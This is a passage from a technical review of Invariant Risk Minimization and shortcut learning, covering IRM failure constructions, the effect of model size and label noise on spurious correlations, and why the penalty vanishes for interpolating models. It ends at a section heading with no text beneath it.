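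The examples in which IRM worked, Example 1 and Colored MNIST, fit this count because each has one spurious feature and two environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect complex data to have far more spurious features than environments. They also extend their results to V-REx and similar methods. Model size cannot explain the failure, because the faulty predictor in the small case is a linear rule with three coefficients.

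### A representation that switches

For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that behaves invariantly on nearly all the training data and like ERM almost everywhere else. The construction uses the fact that nearly all samples from a high-dimensional Gaussian lie at about the same distance from their mean. With 100 spurious features of variance 1, that distance is about 10, so balls of radius 14 around the training means, one for each label in each environment, contain almost every training example. The representation outputs only the invariant features inside these balls and adds the spurious features outside them.

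By their bound, at most about four training examples in a million fall outside these balls, and the share shrinks exponentially as the number of spurious features grows. The penalty is on the order of the square of this share, so it is close to zero. On the few examples outside the balls, the predictor matches ERM and can have a lower loss than the invariant predictor, so it may even achieve a lower value of the objective. In a test environment whose mean is far enough from all the training means, almost every example falls outside the balls and the predictor is equivalent to ERM. If the spurious correlation is also reversed strongly enough, the error rate exceeds about 97%.

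This requires a model flexible enough to recover the hidden features from the input, check whether the spurious ones lie near a known mean, and use different features depending on the result. A linear representation cannot do that. But the model need not be able to memorise individual images, because the number of balls depends on the number of environments and labels, not on the number of training examples.

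Lin and colleagues objected in 2022 that the construction uses a special kind of function. This objection weakens any claim about trained networks, because the theorem shows only that such a function exists, not that gradient descent finds it. A training set of 50,000 images would contain on average less than one example outside the balls, so the data would provide almost no pressure for or against learning the switch. The network's behaviour far from its training data would then depend on the architecture and training procedure, not the IRM objective. A larger model could do better or worse there.

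### A spurious predictor with zero penalty

To show how a spurious predictor can pass IRMv1's scalar test, Kamath and colleagues change the two-bit version of Colored MNIST, where IRMv1 had found the invariant rule. They make shape the stronger signal by lowering the noise so that shape is wrong only 10% of the time, and making colour wrong 20% of the time in one training environment and 25% in the other.

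By symmetry, two numbers describe the predictor. It outputs $a$ when shape and colour both indicate $+1$, and $b$ when shape indicates $+1$ and colour $-1$. If colour is wrong with probability $p$, the slope is zero when

$$a^2(0.9 - 0.8p) + b^2(0.1 + 0.8p) = a(0.9 - p) + b(p - 0.1).$$

For this to hold at two values of $p$, the terms that contain $p$ must balance on their own, which gives

$$(a - b)\left(1 - 0.8(a + b)\right) = 0.$$

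One possibility is $a = b$, so that colour has no effect. The remaining terms then give either $a = b = 0$, the useless predictor, or $a = b = 0.8$, the invariant one. The other possibility is $a + b = 1.25$, which gives $a = 0.956$ and $b = 0.294$, or the reverse. These last two predictors use colour and still have zero penalty, whatever the value of $p$, so adding more environments of the same kind does not exclude them.

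The penalty misses this predictor's errors because they cancel. When shape and colour agree, the best output is 0.946 in the first environment and 0.929 in the second, so the predictor's output of 0.956 is too high in both. When they disagree, the best output is 0.385 in the first and 0.5 in the second, so its output of 0.294 is too low in both. Scaling up both outputs would help with the second kind of input exactly as much as it would hurt with the first. The original constraint rejects this predictor because a classifier that could adjust the two outputs separately would reduce the loss.

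| Predictor | $a$ | $b$ | Loss, colour wrong 20% | Loss, colour wrong 25% | Loss, colour wrong 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.938 | 0.446 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Invariant | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, no limit on $\lambda$ | 0.956 | 0.294 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

IRMv1 selects the third row over the second because the third has lower training loss. As the penalty weight rises from zero, the solution moves smoothly from the first row to the third, so a stronger penalty makes the model rely more on colour. The model can assign any output to each of the four possible inputs, so it already has all the capacity the task allows. The remedy would be to use a more flexible classifier in the penalty rather than change the size of the representation.

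The failure raises the loss without lowering the accuracy. All three predictors always give the same answer as shape, so they are right 90% of the time, even when the correlation between colour and label reverses. An experiment that reported only accuracy would not reveal the failure. Kamath and colleagues also trained networks on Colored MNIST with these noise levels, running each method 100 times with random settings. IRMv1 had about the same test loss as ERM, although the calculation predicts a higher one. The failure was clearer in a network that processed the digit and its colour separately.

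Even the original two-level objective can choose badly when there is more than one invariant predictor. Kamath and colleagues construct environments with two features. Each feature has the same relation to the label in every environment, but no invariant predictor uses both. The loss is always 0.47 with the first feature and $0.47 + 0.09\theta$ with the second, where $\theta$ depends on the environment and lies between $-1/6$ and $1/3$. As $\theta$ rises, the second feature is zero more often and so less informative. If $\theta$ is negative in all the training environments, IRM picks the second feature, whose loss in other environments can rise to almost 0.50, the loss from always predicting zero. This is consistent with Toyota and Fukumizu's theorem, which assumes a much wider set of environments that breaks any invariance not due to the designated inputs.

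### Encoding the environment

The original constraint compares the average label only at feature values that occur in more than one environment. If the representation gives different values in each environment, there is nothing to compare, so the constraint is satisfied automatically. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization*, argue that networks can satisfy the constraint this way, and they built a variant of Colored MNIST to test the claim.

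In their first training environment 90% of the labels are 1, and in their second only 10% are. A representation that identified only the environment would therefore predict the label with 90% accuracy, compared with 75% for shape. It would assign label 1 a probability of 0.9 in the first environment and 0.1 in the second. IRMv1 would not penalise it, because these probabilities match the label frequencies exactly and no rescaling would reduce the loss in either environment. The cross-entropy loss would be 0.33, compared with 0.56 for the best rule based on shape.

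The network receives only the image, so it has to infer the environment from colour. With probability $\rho$, images labelled 1 are green in the first environment and blue in the second, and images labelled 0 are red in both. Guo and colleagues found that IRM's test accuracy fell sharply once $\rho$ passed 0.75, the accuracy of predicting the label from shape. Balancing the two classes within each environment did not fix this. They report that adding a second penalty, which pushes the representations of same-class images from different environments to overlap, greatly improved the results.

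The original Colored MNIST has no such shortcut, because about half the labels are 1 in each training environment, so knowing the environment does not help predict the label. This makes it an easy test, since real data sources often differ in how common each class is. Rosenfeld and colleagues' switching representation is a related failure. Kamath and colleagues point out that this representation depends on training environments that barely overlap, which allows it to "memorize" them.

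For IRM to fail, a model needs only enough capacity to tell the environments apart, which is very little for coloured digits. Guo and colleagues suggest that representations with more dimensions are less likely to overlap across environments. If so, Toyota and Fukumizu's advice to make the feature space large involves a trade-off, because a wide representation can hold all the invariant information but also leaves more room to keep the environments separate.

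### How much the environments differ

IRM can also fail when there are enough training environments but they are too alike. Choe, Ham and Park (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization*, used the two training environments of Colored MNIST, which differ in how often colour disagrees with the label. They varied the gap between the two rates while keeping their average at 20%. With no gap, colour is as stable as shape, and no method can tell which of them is spurious. IRMv1's test accuracy was above chance once the gap reached 5 percentage points, and it kept rising with the gap until it neared the 70.6% of a model trained on greyscale images. The network and the amount of data were the same throughout, so neither explains the improvement.

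The two-bit example suggests why the improvement is gradual. If the average colour error stays the same, the squared slopes of the ERM rule are proportional to the square of the gap, while the extra training loss of the invariant rule does not depend on the gap. Halving the gap therefore quadruples the penalty weight at which the invariant rule overtakes the ERM rule. That weight was about 87 with colour wrong 10% and 20% of the time, and it would be about 350 at 12.5% and 17.5%.

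Choe and colleagues also let the label noise differ between environments, so that shape was no longer perfectly invariant. With colour error rates of 10% and 20%, a 5-point gap in label noise did no harm, and test accuracy was 70.4%. When the gap reached 10 points, the same as the gap for colour, accuracy was close to chance. With larger gaps, it fell towards the level of ERM. IRMv1 thus favours whichever feature is more stable across the training environments, which can be the shortcut.

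A recent theoretical paper looks at how the penalty acts on a single feature. Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, apply Landau theory, which physicists use to describe phase transitions, to IRM and related methods. Let $\beta$ be the model's coefficient on a feature $X$, and let $c_e = \mathbb{E}[X^eY^e]$ and $q_e = \mathbb{E}[(X^e)^2]$. For squared error, the IRMv1 penalty is then the average over environments of

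$$\left(q_e\beta^2 - c_e\beta\right)^2.$$

When $\beta$ is small, the IRMv1 penalty is roughly $\beta^2$ times the average of $c_e^2$, so it depends on the strength of the correlation rather than on how much it varies between environments. (In V-REx, the corresponding term depends on the variance of $c_e$, provided the environments have equal risk when the coefficient is zero.) IRMv1 therefore penalises stable and spurious features alike at first. At larger coefficients, the penalty on a stable feature falls back to zero at $\beta = c_e/q_e$, which is the same in every environment. For a spurious feature, this ratio changes between environments, so the penalty dips but does not reach zero.

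Wang and colleagues predict from the shape of this expression that reliance on a shortcut may drop suddenly rather than steadily as the penalty weight rises. When the colour bit of Colored MNIST is the only input, with $c_e$ equal to 0.6 and 0.8 and $q_e$ equal to 1, the best coefficient stays near 0.69 until the weight reaches about 50, then drops to about 0.01. The local minimum near 0.69 remains at any weight, so gradient descent that starts there can get stuck.

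Wang and colleagues found such irregular paths for IRM both in simple two-layer models and in neural networks. The broad patterns persisted across networks of different depths, but the changes occurred at different penalty weights. A comparison of model sizes at one penalty weight could therefore include one network before its drop and another after it, and the difference would look like an effect of capacity.

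## Do smaller models rely on spurious correlations less than larger ones?

Model sizes are easier to compare under ERM than under IRM, because ERM has no penalty weight to tune. Even so, the two arguments about size conflict. Smaller models might rely on a shortcut less because they cannot memorise its exceptions, or more because shortcuts are simpler to learn.

### The memorisation argument

Sagawa and colleagues give each example a label $y$ and a spurious attribute $a$, each equal to $+1$ or $-1$. In the two majority groups $a = y$, and in the two minority groups $a = -y$. A model with enough capacity can reach zero training error in at least two ways. It can use the spurious features to predict $a$ as the label and memorise the minority examples, or it can estimate $y$ from the "core" features, which reflect the label itself, and memorise every example where those features point to the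 wrong label. They hypothesise that training favours the solution that memorises fewer examples.

In their synthetic dataset, a model has fewer examples to memorise if it uses the spurious features than if it uses the core ones. The dataset has 3,000 examples, 90% of them in the majority groups, with 100 core features and 100 spurious ones. The spurious features predict $a$ almost perfectly, so a model that uses them has to memorise only the 300 minority examples. The core features are much noisier. Even their average has the wrong sign for about 16% of examples, so a model that uses them has to memorise about 480.

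A model too small to memorise its training data will make some mistakes on it, and the best rule for it depends on how much weight the loss gives each mistake. Sagawa and colleagues reweighted the loss, dividing each example's loss by its group's share of the data so that all four groups, including the minority ones, count equally. Under this loss, a model that relies on the shortcut gets two of the four groups wrong and does no better than guessing, while one that relies on the core features is wrong on 16% of each group. A small model therefore does best with the core features. A large model can still use the shortcut, because it can bring its loss to zero by memorising the minority examples.

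They prove a version of this for a linear model with one core feature, one spurious feature and $N$ noise features that carry no information about the label. When $N$ is very large, the noise vectors of different examples are almost perpendicular, so the model can correct its output on one training example with almost no effect on the others. Suppose each noise vector has squared length $\sigma^2$, and the core and spurious features leave example $i$ short of a required margin of 1 by $s_i$. Correcting that example then adds $s_i^2/\sigma^2$ to the squared norm of the weights. Gradient descent on the logistic loss converges, up to scale, to the smallest-norm solution that gives every example the required margin, so in effect it favours the features that leave the smallest total squared shortfall.

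One can work out which feature that is when the spurious feature equals $a$ exactly, the core feature is $y$ plus noise of variance 1, and there are many examples relative to $\sigma^2$. Let $q$ be the minority's share of the data. With a weight $g$ on the spurious feature, majority examples fall short by $1 - g$ and minority examples by $1 + g$. The average squared shortfall is lowest at $g = 1 - 2q$, where it equals

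$$4q(1-q).$$

For the core feature alone, the lowest average is about 0.46, whatever the value of $q$. With a minority of 10% the shortcut costs 0.36 and is the cheaper of the two, while with a minority of 20% it costs 0.64. The two are equal at about 13%. (The real solution can mix both features, so this shows only which way it leans.)

The theorem covers a more extreme case, with at least 2,000 majority examples for every minority example and a nearly noiseless spurious feature. With enough noise features, the worst-group error is at least two-thirds with high probability. Reweighted training keeps this error below a quarter when there are no noise features and data is unlimited.

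### What reweighting contributes

Sagawa and colleagues also tested the argument on two image datasets. CelebA contains photographs of faces. The task is to tell blond hair from other colours, and gender is the spurious attribute. Waterbirds contains images of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds that usually match the type of bird. Model size means network width for CelebA, and the number of random features for Waterbirds and the synthetic data. The table gives worst-group test error in per cent.

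| Dataset | Reweighted, best small model | Reweighted, overparameterised | ERM, any size |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6 | above 60 | above 50 |
| Waterbirds | 26.6 | 42.4 at best | about 44 |
| Synthetic | 28.5 | about 55 | above 48 |

The best small models had not fitted their training data. Their worst-group training error was 12.4% on CelebA and 17.7% on Waterbirds. Larger models reached zero training error and a lower average test error but did worse on the smallest groups (blond men in CelebA and waterbirds on land in Waterbirds).

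Two checks on the synthetic data support the proposed explanation. An overparameterised model had the lowest worst-group error when the researchers replaced the spurious features with noise centred on zero, and also when they kept those features but made the majority and minority groups equally large. Larger models did worse only when the training data contained a shortcut that rarely failed.

The last column is the one that concerns ordinary training, and it shows no advantage for small models. With the synthetic data, one can see why no change of size would help. Let $\bar{x}$ be the average of the core features, and treat $a$ as known. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds that the label is $+1$ are

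$$2\bar{x} + a \log 9,$$

since $a$ matches the label nine times out of ten. For a minority example with $y = +1$ and $a = -1$, this gives the wrong answer whenever $\bar{x}$ is below 1.10, which happens 54% of the time. The error on majority examples is 1.8%, and the overall error is 7%. The most accurate possible predictor for this training distribution thus gets more than half of the minority wrong. ERM is supposed to approach that predictor, and the measured values are close to it, with a worst-group error above 48% at every size and an average error of 9.0% at best.

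Reweighting changes the best predictor. In the reweighted data, the spurious feature $a$ matches the label half the time, so the term $a \log 9$ disappears and the best predictor is wrong 16% of the time in every group. A small model can move towards this predictor. An overparameterised linear model does not, because the smallest-norm solution that fits every example is the same with or without the weights. Sagawa and colleagues state this equivalence and use it in their proof. In their experiments, making the model larger removed a benefit of reweighting that models trained without it did not have.

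Discarding data to balance the groups works where reweighting fails. When every group was cut to the size of the smallest, leaving 3.4% of CelebA and 4.6% of Waterbirds, and models were trained with ordinary average loss, larger models did better both on average and on the worst group. On CelebA, an overparameterised model trained this way had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small model trained on all the data with reweighting, at about the same average error of 11%. This may be because balancing the groups makes $q$ one half, which in the calculation above raises the cost of the shortcut to 1.0, more than twice that of the core feature.

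Subsampling CelebA to four groups of equal size keeps 3.4% of the images, so the smallest group, blond men, makes up less than 1% of the training set. A small network trained with ERM could misclassify all of them and lose less than one percentage point of training accuracy. The claim that a small model must learn a rule that covers the exceptions therefore assumes that the exceptions are common or carry extra weight in training.

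*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* likewise distinguishes training with a reweighted objective, where it notes that the harm from overparameterisation appeared, from ERM, which it studies instead. It applies its analysis of regularised linear regression to overparameterised nonlinear models, which suggests that, under ERM, size matters partly through the regularisation that comes with it.

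### Shortcuts as the simpler pattern

Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate their view that low-capacity solutions favour shortcuts with a regression problem:

$$Y = 10^6\, X_1 \cdot \alpha_1, \qquad X_2 = 10^6\, e\, Y\, \alpha_2.$$

Here $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are vectors of length 1, and $e$ is 1 in one training environment and 10 in the other. With $2n$ inputs and $n$ examples, the problem is overparameterised. Predicting $Y$ from its cause $X_1$ takes a weight vector of length $10^6$, while predicting it from its effect $X_2$ takes one of length $10^{-6}$ in the first environment and $10^{-7}$ in the second. Gradient descent tends towards small weights, so Arjovsky and colleagues expect it to rely on $X_2$.

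That is right with data from only one environment, because $X_2$ gives a perfect fit with weights about $10^{12}$ times smaller. But $X_2$ alone cannot fit the pooled data, because the two environments need different weights. If $Y$ has the same spread in each, the best single weight is about $1.09 \times 10^{-7}$, which gives predictions that are 11% of the true value in the first environment and 109% in the second. On average, this leaves 40% of the squared size of $Y$ unexplained, so a model with zero training error has to use $X_1$ as well. The example is more convincing for a model whose weights must stay small. If the length of the weight vector could not exceed 1, $X_1$ could contribute at most a millionth of what is needed, and $X_2$ would be the only useful input.

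Capacity here means weight norm rather than parameter count, since both regressions have $n$ parameters. The example also depends on the units of the inputs, and rescaling every input to the same variance would remove most of the difference. Whether shortcuts are simpler in real data has to be tested empirically.

Some methods for removing shortcuts assume that small models rely on them. In *Learning from others' mistakes*, Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020) trained a small language model, TinyBERT, on the same data as the larger BERT-base. The task was to judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In the training set, MNLI, a negation such as "not" in the second sentence often goes with contradiction, and many shared words often go with implication. TinyBERT picked up both patterns. Of 1,000 training examples that it got wrong with high confidence, it had labelled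 46% as contradictions, almost all with a negation in the second sentence, and 51% as implications, most with many shared words.

The researchers then tested the models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs with high word overlap. The first sentence implies the second in only half of the pairs, but the shortcut predicts an implication in all of them. The table gives mean accuracy in per cent over six runs.

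| Model | Parameters | MNLI | HANS, shortcut right | HANS, shortcut wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyBERT | 4 million | 66.9 | 99.8 | 0.4 |
| BERT-base | 110 million | 84.5 | 98.1 | 26.7 |
| BERT-base trained on TinyBERT's errors | 110 million | 81.4 | 81.1 | 56.4 |

TinyBERT is worse at the task in general, but guessing would not produce a score of 0.4%. TinyBERT judged nearly every pair with shared words to be an implication. Under ordinary training, the larger model relied on the shortcut less, the opposite of what one would expect from the memorisation argument. Both networks had been pre-trained on other text, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of parameter count.

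For the last row, Sanh and colleagues froze TinyBERT, added its output scores to those of BERT-base, and trained BERT-base so that the combined scores gave the correct answer. BERT-base therefore learns little from examples that TinyBERT already gets right with high confidence, and has to compensate on those that TinyBERT confidently gets wrong. With this training, BERT-base more than doubled its accuracy on pairs where the shortcut fails, while its accuracy on MNLI fell by about three points. BERT-base thus had the capacity to rely on the shortcut much less, but ordinary training did not use that capacity.

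In *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles*, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2020) train a small and a large model together, then discard the small one. During training they combine the two models' predictions and add a small extra loss on the small model's own predictions to encourage it to learn the patterns it can represent. They also push the two models to be independent given the label, so that the large one does not also learn the shortcut. The method improved results on all their test sets, which covered language, questions about images (where the gain was 10 points), and objects against misleading backgrounds.

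When Clark and colleagues trained the small model by itself first and then froze it, as in earlier work, the large model always performed poorly, sometimes close to chance. They think the small models, which had up to half as many parameters as the large ones, had learned much of the real task along with the shortcut, so the large model avoided valid solutions too. Using two models of equal capacity also failed. To learn only the shortcut, a small model must have enough capacity to represent it but too little to learn the real pattern. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that a given bias is not guaranteed to be simpler than the real pattern.

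### Larger models under ERM

Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) ran the most direct test of size under ordinary training in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*. They varied the depth and width of several image networks and of BERT, starting from either random or pre-trained weights. The datasets were Waterbirds, two CelebA tasks, and MultiNLI, the sentence dataset that Sanh and colleagues also used.

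In almost every setting, larger models did no worse than smaller ones on the worst group. With pre-trained models, worst-group accuracy rose steadily with size on Waterbirds and MultiNLI and stayed about the same on CelebA. On Waterbirds, a pre-trained 152-layer network had about 18% lower worst-group error than an 18-layer one. For models trained from random weights, worst-group accuracy showed no clear trend with size.

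These results are compatible with those of Sagawa and colleagues, who also found that larger models did no worse under ERM. When Pham and colleagues repeated the earlier set-up, with random features on top of a fixed network, worst-group error on Waterbirds again settled near 50%. The error fell when they enlarged the whole pre-trained network. Larger pre-trained networks may start with better features for telling birds apart, so the trend could reflect pre-training as much as capacity.

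The experiments also leave part of the size range untested. Except in the repeated set-up, the networks trained until they fitted nearly all of their training data, so even the smaller ones could memorise exceptions. The comparison therefore cannot show what happens when a model is too small to memorise them, which is where the memorisation argument predicts an improvement.

### Label noise and the cost of memorising

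A model has more to memorise when labels are noisy, whichever feature it uses. *Understanding Domain Generalization* (Qiao and Low, 2024) analyses this effect in an overparameterised linear classifier trained with ERM. In its setup, the invariant features separate the two classes perfectly before noise flips a share $\eta$ of the labels. The spurious features match the clean label in a share $\gamma$ of the $n$ examples.

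The number of exceptions follows from these shares. A classifier that uses the invariant features has to memorise the flipped labels, $n\eta$ in all. One that uses the spurious features has to memorise the flipped labels where the shortcut was right and the unflipped ones where it was wrong. That comes to $n[\gamma\eta + (1-\gamma)(1-\eta)]$, which exceeds $n\eta$ by

$$n(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta).$$

In a simulation with 1,000 training examples and $\gamma = 0.99$, the shortcut leaves 10 exceptions to memorise without noise, and the invariant features leave none. With 25% noise, the shortcut leaves 255 and the invariant features leave 250. The noise cuts the advantage of the invariant features from 10 examples to 5, while adding about 250 to both totals.

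If each extra exception adds an average of $C$ to the squared norm of the weights, the shortcut solution is the smaller one when

$$\|w_{\text{inv}}\|^2 - \|w_{\text{spu}}\|^2 \ge n(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta)\,C.$$

The left side contains only the weights on the features, so it measures how much more complex the invariant pattern is. The right side measures the extra memorising that the shortcut requires. Qiao and Low prove that, with high probability, this condition is enough to make the shortcut solution the smaller of the two, and gradient descent then tends towards it. More noise or a stronger correlation makes the condition easier to meet, and more data makes it harder.

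The inequality also connects the memorisation and simplicity arguments, if it is read more loosely than the proof allows. A larger model can usually memorise an example more easily, which lowers $C$ and favours the shortcut. It may also represent a complex pattern such as shape more easily, which lowers the left side and favours the invariant features. The effect of size depends on which of the two falls more. In the synthetic data of Sagawa and colleagues, the two features are equally easy to learn, so only the difficulty of memorising matters. They acknowledge that a model could instead fail to learn a true rule because the rule is more complex, and leave that case to later work. A network as small as TinyBERT may have too little capacity for the real pattern.

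Qiao and Low varied the noise and the amount of data in their main experiments, but not the model size. In the simulation, the model almost always classified minority examples correctly without noise, but its error on them rose sharply as noise increased. This shows that noise does harm when a model can memorise, but not that a smaller model would have done better.

Qiao and Low also tested label noise on real images, using a pre-trained 50-layer network. With 10% of the labels flipped, ERM's worst-group accuracy fell from 81.5% to 64.6% on a two-environment version of Waterbirds, and from 71.7% to 65.4% on a similar version of CelebA. Wrong labels inevitably reduce accuracy somewhat, so these figures do not show how much of the drop came from greater reliance on the shortcut. Memorisation was less severe on Waterbirds than in their synthetic tests, which they attribute to pre-training and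 data augmentation. They also question whether gender, the usual shortcut in CelebA, is the simpler feature, since it may be harder to detect than hair colour.

### Shortcuts that remain at any size

Both the simplicity argument and the theorem about label noise concern cases in which the invariant feature would predict the clean labels at least as well as the shortcut. When the shortcut is the better predictor in training, as colour is in Colored MNIST, even a tiny model uses it. Li (2026), in *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, proves this for a classifier with just two weights. One input, $Z$, matches the label equally often in every environment, and the other, $S$, is a shortcut whose reliability varies. Let $\gamma$ now stand for the correlation of $Z$ with the label, and $\bar{\rho}$ for the average correlation of $S$ in training. (A correlation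 of 0 means that the input is right half the time, and 1 that it is always right.)

If $Z$ is always right, ERM with a small penalty on the weights gives $S$ a positive weight but $Z$ a larger one, so the classifier makes no errors in any environment. If $Z$ is noisy, the classifier follows $S$ alone when $\bar{\rho} > \gamma$. In Colored MNIST, accuracies of 75% for shape and 85% for colour give $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\bar{\rho} = 0.7$, so the classifier should follow colour.

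More data does not help here. For a learner that simply picks whichever of the two inputs made fewer training errors, Li bounds the probability of picking the shortcut from below by

$$1 - \exp\left(-\frac{n(\bar{\rho}-\gamma)^2}{8}\right).$$

With the Colored MNIST values, that is already 99.3% at 1,000 examples. In Qiao and Low's theorem, more data favours the invariant features because the shortcut has more exceptions than they do, whereas in Li's noisy case it has fewer. Relying on the shortcut is also not always harmful. With the values from Li's simulations ($\gamma = 0.55$ and $\bar{\rho} = 0.80$) and unlimited data, the classifier has an error of 65% if the shortcut's correlation at test is $-0.30$, but only 15% if it is $0.70$, compared with 22.5% for the invariant rule.

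Some AI safety researchers apply similar reasoning to training ever larger models on fixed, diverse datasets. They expect causal confusion, in which a model misjudges which parts of its environment cause which others. Suppose a model uses whether people are wearing shorts to predict whether they will buy ice cream, and the data do not record the weather. Say that people in shorts buy ice cream on 80% of sunny days and 20% of cloudy ones. If three-quarters of the training examples with shorts come from sunny days, the best prediction for someone in shorts is 65%. In a place where only a quarter of such examples come from sunny days, it is 35%. A larger model trained with ERM, or one trained on more data of the same kind, still converges on 65%. Adding examples from the cloudier place changes the prediction, but it cannot be correct for both places unless the model can tell them apart.

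Predicting ice cream sales from how many people wear shorts can be useful as long as the weather pattern stays the same. The researchers worry more about systems that act on such predictions, since persuading people to wear shorts would not sell ice cream. Their argument assumes that the input leaves out something relevant, so that even a perfect model could not reach zero training loss. This assumption is less likely to hold for models with long and varied inputs, because a larger model may infer the weather from other clues, and its capacity would then reduce its reliance on shorts.

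Others object that large language models are also trained on a great deal of text about causes and effects, and may learn to reason about them correctly. The proponents find this plausible but doubt it will make the models' internal reasoning reliable. In their view, the most important open question is whether fine-tuning, a shorter round of training after the main one, can correct spurious correlations that a model has already learned. One reply to their argument is based on evidence that pre-trained networks already contain usable invariant features, and that retraining only the last layer can be enough to make a network rely on them.

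## Does IRM need a large model or a small one?

The size of a model affects which pattern it learns under ERM, and under IRM it also affects whether the penalty distinguishes invariant patterns from spurious ones. A model can be too small to represent the invariant relation, or so large for its data that it brings the penalty to zero while still relying on the spurious feature.

### A model too small for the invariant relation

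Arjovsky and colleagues end their paper with a dialogue in which two fictional students, Eric and Irma, discuss when ERM goes wrong. Irma illustrates insufficient capacity with one input and no noise:

$$X^e \sim \text{Gaussian}(0, e), \qquad Y^e = (X^e)^2.$$

$X$ is the only cause of $Y$, and the relation between them never changes. The environments differ only in $e$, the variance of $X$. For a linear model $\hat{Y} = aX$, the best slope is

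$$a = \frac{\mathbb{E}[XY]}{\mathbb{E}[X^2]} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[X^3]}{e} = 0,$$

because the positive and negative values of $X^3$ cancel. The slope is zero in every environment, so the only invariant linear rule is the null predictor, $\hat{Y} = 0$.

Adding a constant term does not help. For $f = aX + b$, the penalty is zero when $\mathbb{E}[f^2] = \mathbb{E}[fY]$, which works out as

$$b^2 + e(a^2 - b) = 0.$$

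If this holds for two values of $e$, then $b$ and $a$ must both be zero. By contrast, a model that can compute $X^2$ has an invariant rule that is exactly right. Capacity here means whether the model's set of functions contains the right one. Adding a thousand inputs unrelated to $X^2$ would raise the parameter count without solving the problem.

The example has no spurious feature, so we add one. Let $Z = Y + N$ be an effect of $Y$, where $N$ is independent noise with variance 1, and let $e$ be 1 in one environment and 2 in the other. A linear model without a constant term can now use $X$ and $Z$. ERM gives the true cause $X$ a coefficient of zero and the effect $Z$ a coefficient of 0.88, for a mean squared error of 0.88. The null predictor has an error of 7.5 but is still the only linear rule with zero penalty. The model therefore still relies on $Z$ when the penalty is light, and its predictions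 are close to zero when the penalty is very heavy.

Eric concludes that invariance should be more likely to succeed when capacity is high. For low-capacity problems, he would use cross-validation to lower the penalty weight and fall back on ERM. This is reasonable if the correlation with $Z$ will persist, but it gives up the protection IRM was meant to provide.

A high-capacity model does not necessarily need IRM. Once the model can compute $X^2$, ERM finds the right rule in this example without a penalty, because that rule has zero error. Eric makes the same point about problems in which some available predictor has zero error everywhere, though he adds that ERM would need data from many environments. IRM can help when $Y$ also contains noise, because $Z$ then carries information about that noise and ERM uses it.

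In his thesis, Arjovsky repeats the quadratic example but states the conclusion more cautiously. He expects invariance to work when a model can capture the phenomenon at least approximately, which could mean a high-capacity model or simply the right one. He also distinguishes limiting the set of functions from limiting the size of the weights. He argues that a penalty on squared weights makes a model average over all the available correlations, even with infinite data and a perfect invariant feature. Suppose $Y = X_1$ exactly, $X_1$ has variance 1, and $X_2$ is $Y$ plus noise of variance 1. Least squares gives $X_1$ a coefficient of 1 and $X_2$ a coefficient of 0. Adding the sum of the squared coefficients to the loss changes these to 0.4 and 0.2, so the model now also relies on $X_2$, which is an effect of $Y$ rather than a cause.

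The two experiments in the original paper do not compare model sizes, so the advice to use high capacity rests on these examples.

### Why the penalty vanishes when a model fits everything

Eric and Irma also hope that an invariance penalty will keep overparameterised models from settling on simple but spurious solutions. Arjovsky's thesis goes further and expects invariance to matter especially in high-dimensional, overparameterised problems. Lin, Dong and colleagues, in *Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove a result that conflicts with these expectations.

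Suppose the training set is finite, the loss is never negative, and some representation $\bar{\Phi}$ with classifier $\bar{w}$ has zero training risk in every environment. The argument has three steps:

1. No classifier on $\bar{\Phi}$ can have a risk below zero. So $\bar{w}$ is optimal in every environment, and the IRM constraint holds.
2. The total training risk is zero, and no other predictor can have a lower one. So $\bar{w} \circ \bar{\Phi}$ solves the IRM problem.
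3. As a function of the classifier, each environment's risk is at its minimum at $\bar{w}$. If the risk is differentiable, its slope there is zero, and so is the IRMv1 penalty. The whole objective equals zero, its lowest possible value, whatever the penalty weight.

Since the proof makes no assumption about which features $\bar{\Phi}$ uses, every interpolating model solves IRM, including those that rely on spurious features. The result extends to V-REx because the variance of the risks is zero when every risk is zero. For models with near-zero loss, Lin and colleagues show that if every risk is at most $\epsilon$, the V-REx penalty is at most $\epsilon^2$.

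If a model can interpolate its training data, every exact solution of the IRM problem does so. In Colored MNIST, the rule that uses only shape gets 25% of the noisy training labels wrong, so its loss is positive, and a model with enough capacity can always reach a lower objective by memorising the labels. Better optimisation does not remove this problem, because the intended predictor is no longer the optimum.

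The penalty cannot distinguish between networks that fit the training data perfectly, even if they generalise differently. Two networks could fit 10,000 images from the training environments of Colored MNIST perfectly, one by using shape and memorising the roughly 2,500 images whose labels disagree with it, and the other by using colour and memorising about 1,500. Both would have zero loss and zero penalty. If the memorised images did not affect predictions on new ones, the shape network would score 75% in the test environment and the colour network 10%.

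Cross-entropy never quite reaches zero, but the penalty still vanishes as the model becomes more confident. Let $m$ be the margin, meaning the model's output multiplied by the correct label, $+1$ or $-1$. If every training example has the same margin, the slope with respect to the dummy classifier is

$$-\frac{m}{1 + e^m}.$$

At a margin of 5, the squared gradient in the IRM penalty is 0.0011, or about 11 after multiplying by a penalty weight of 10,000. At a margin of 10, the weighted penalty is 0.002. Once the model classifies all its training data correctly with a margin above about 1.3, it can reduce the penalty by becoming more confident, without changing any of its decisions.

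The theorem does not show that IRM training always ends in a spurious solution. An interpolating model that relies on invariant features is also a solution, and the penalty may steer training towards it before the model has fitted all the training data. In Arjovsky and colleagues' overparameterised regression, for example, the penalty would exclude a rule that used only the effect, but would allow a mixture of cause and effect that fitted both environments exactly. Arjovsky notes that his theory uses conditional expectations and so assumes enough data in each environment.

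### Watching the penalty disappear

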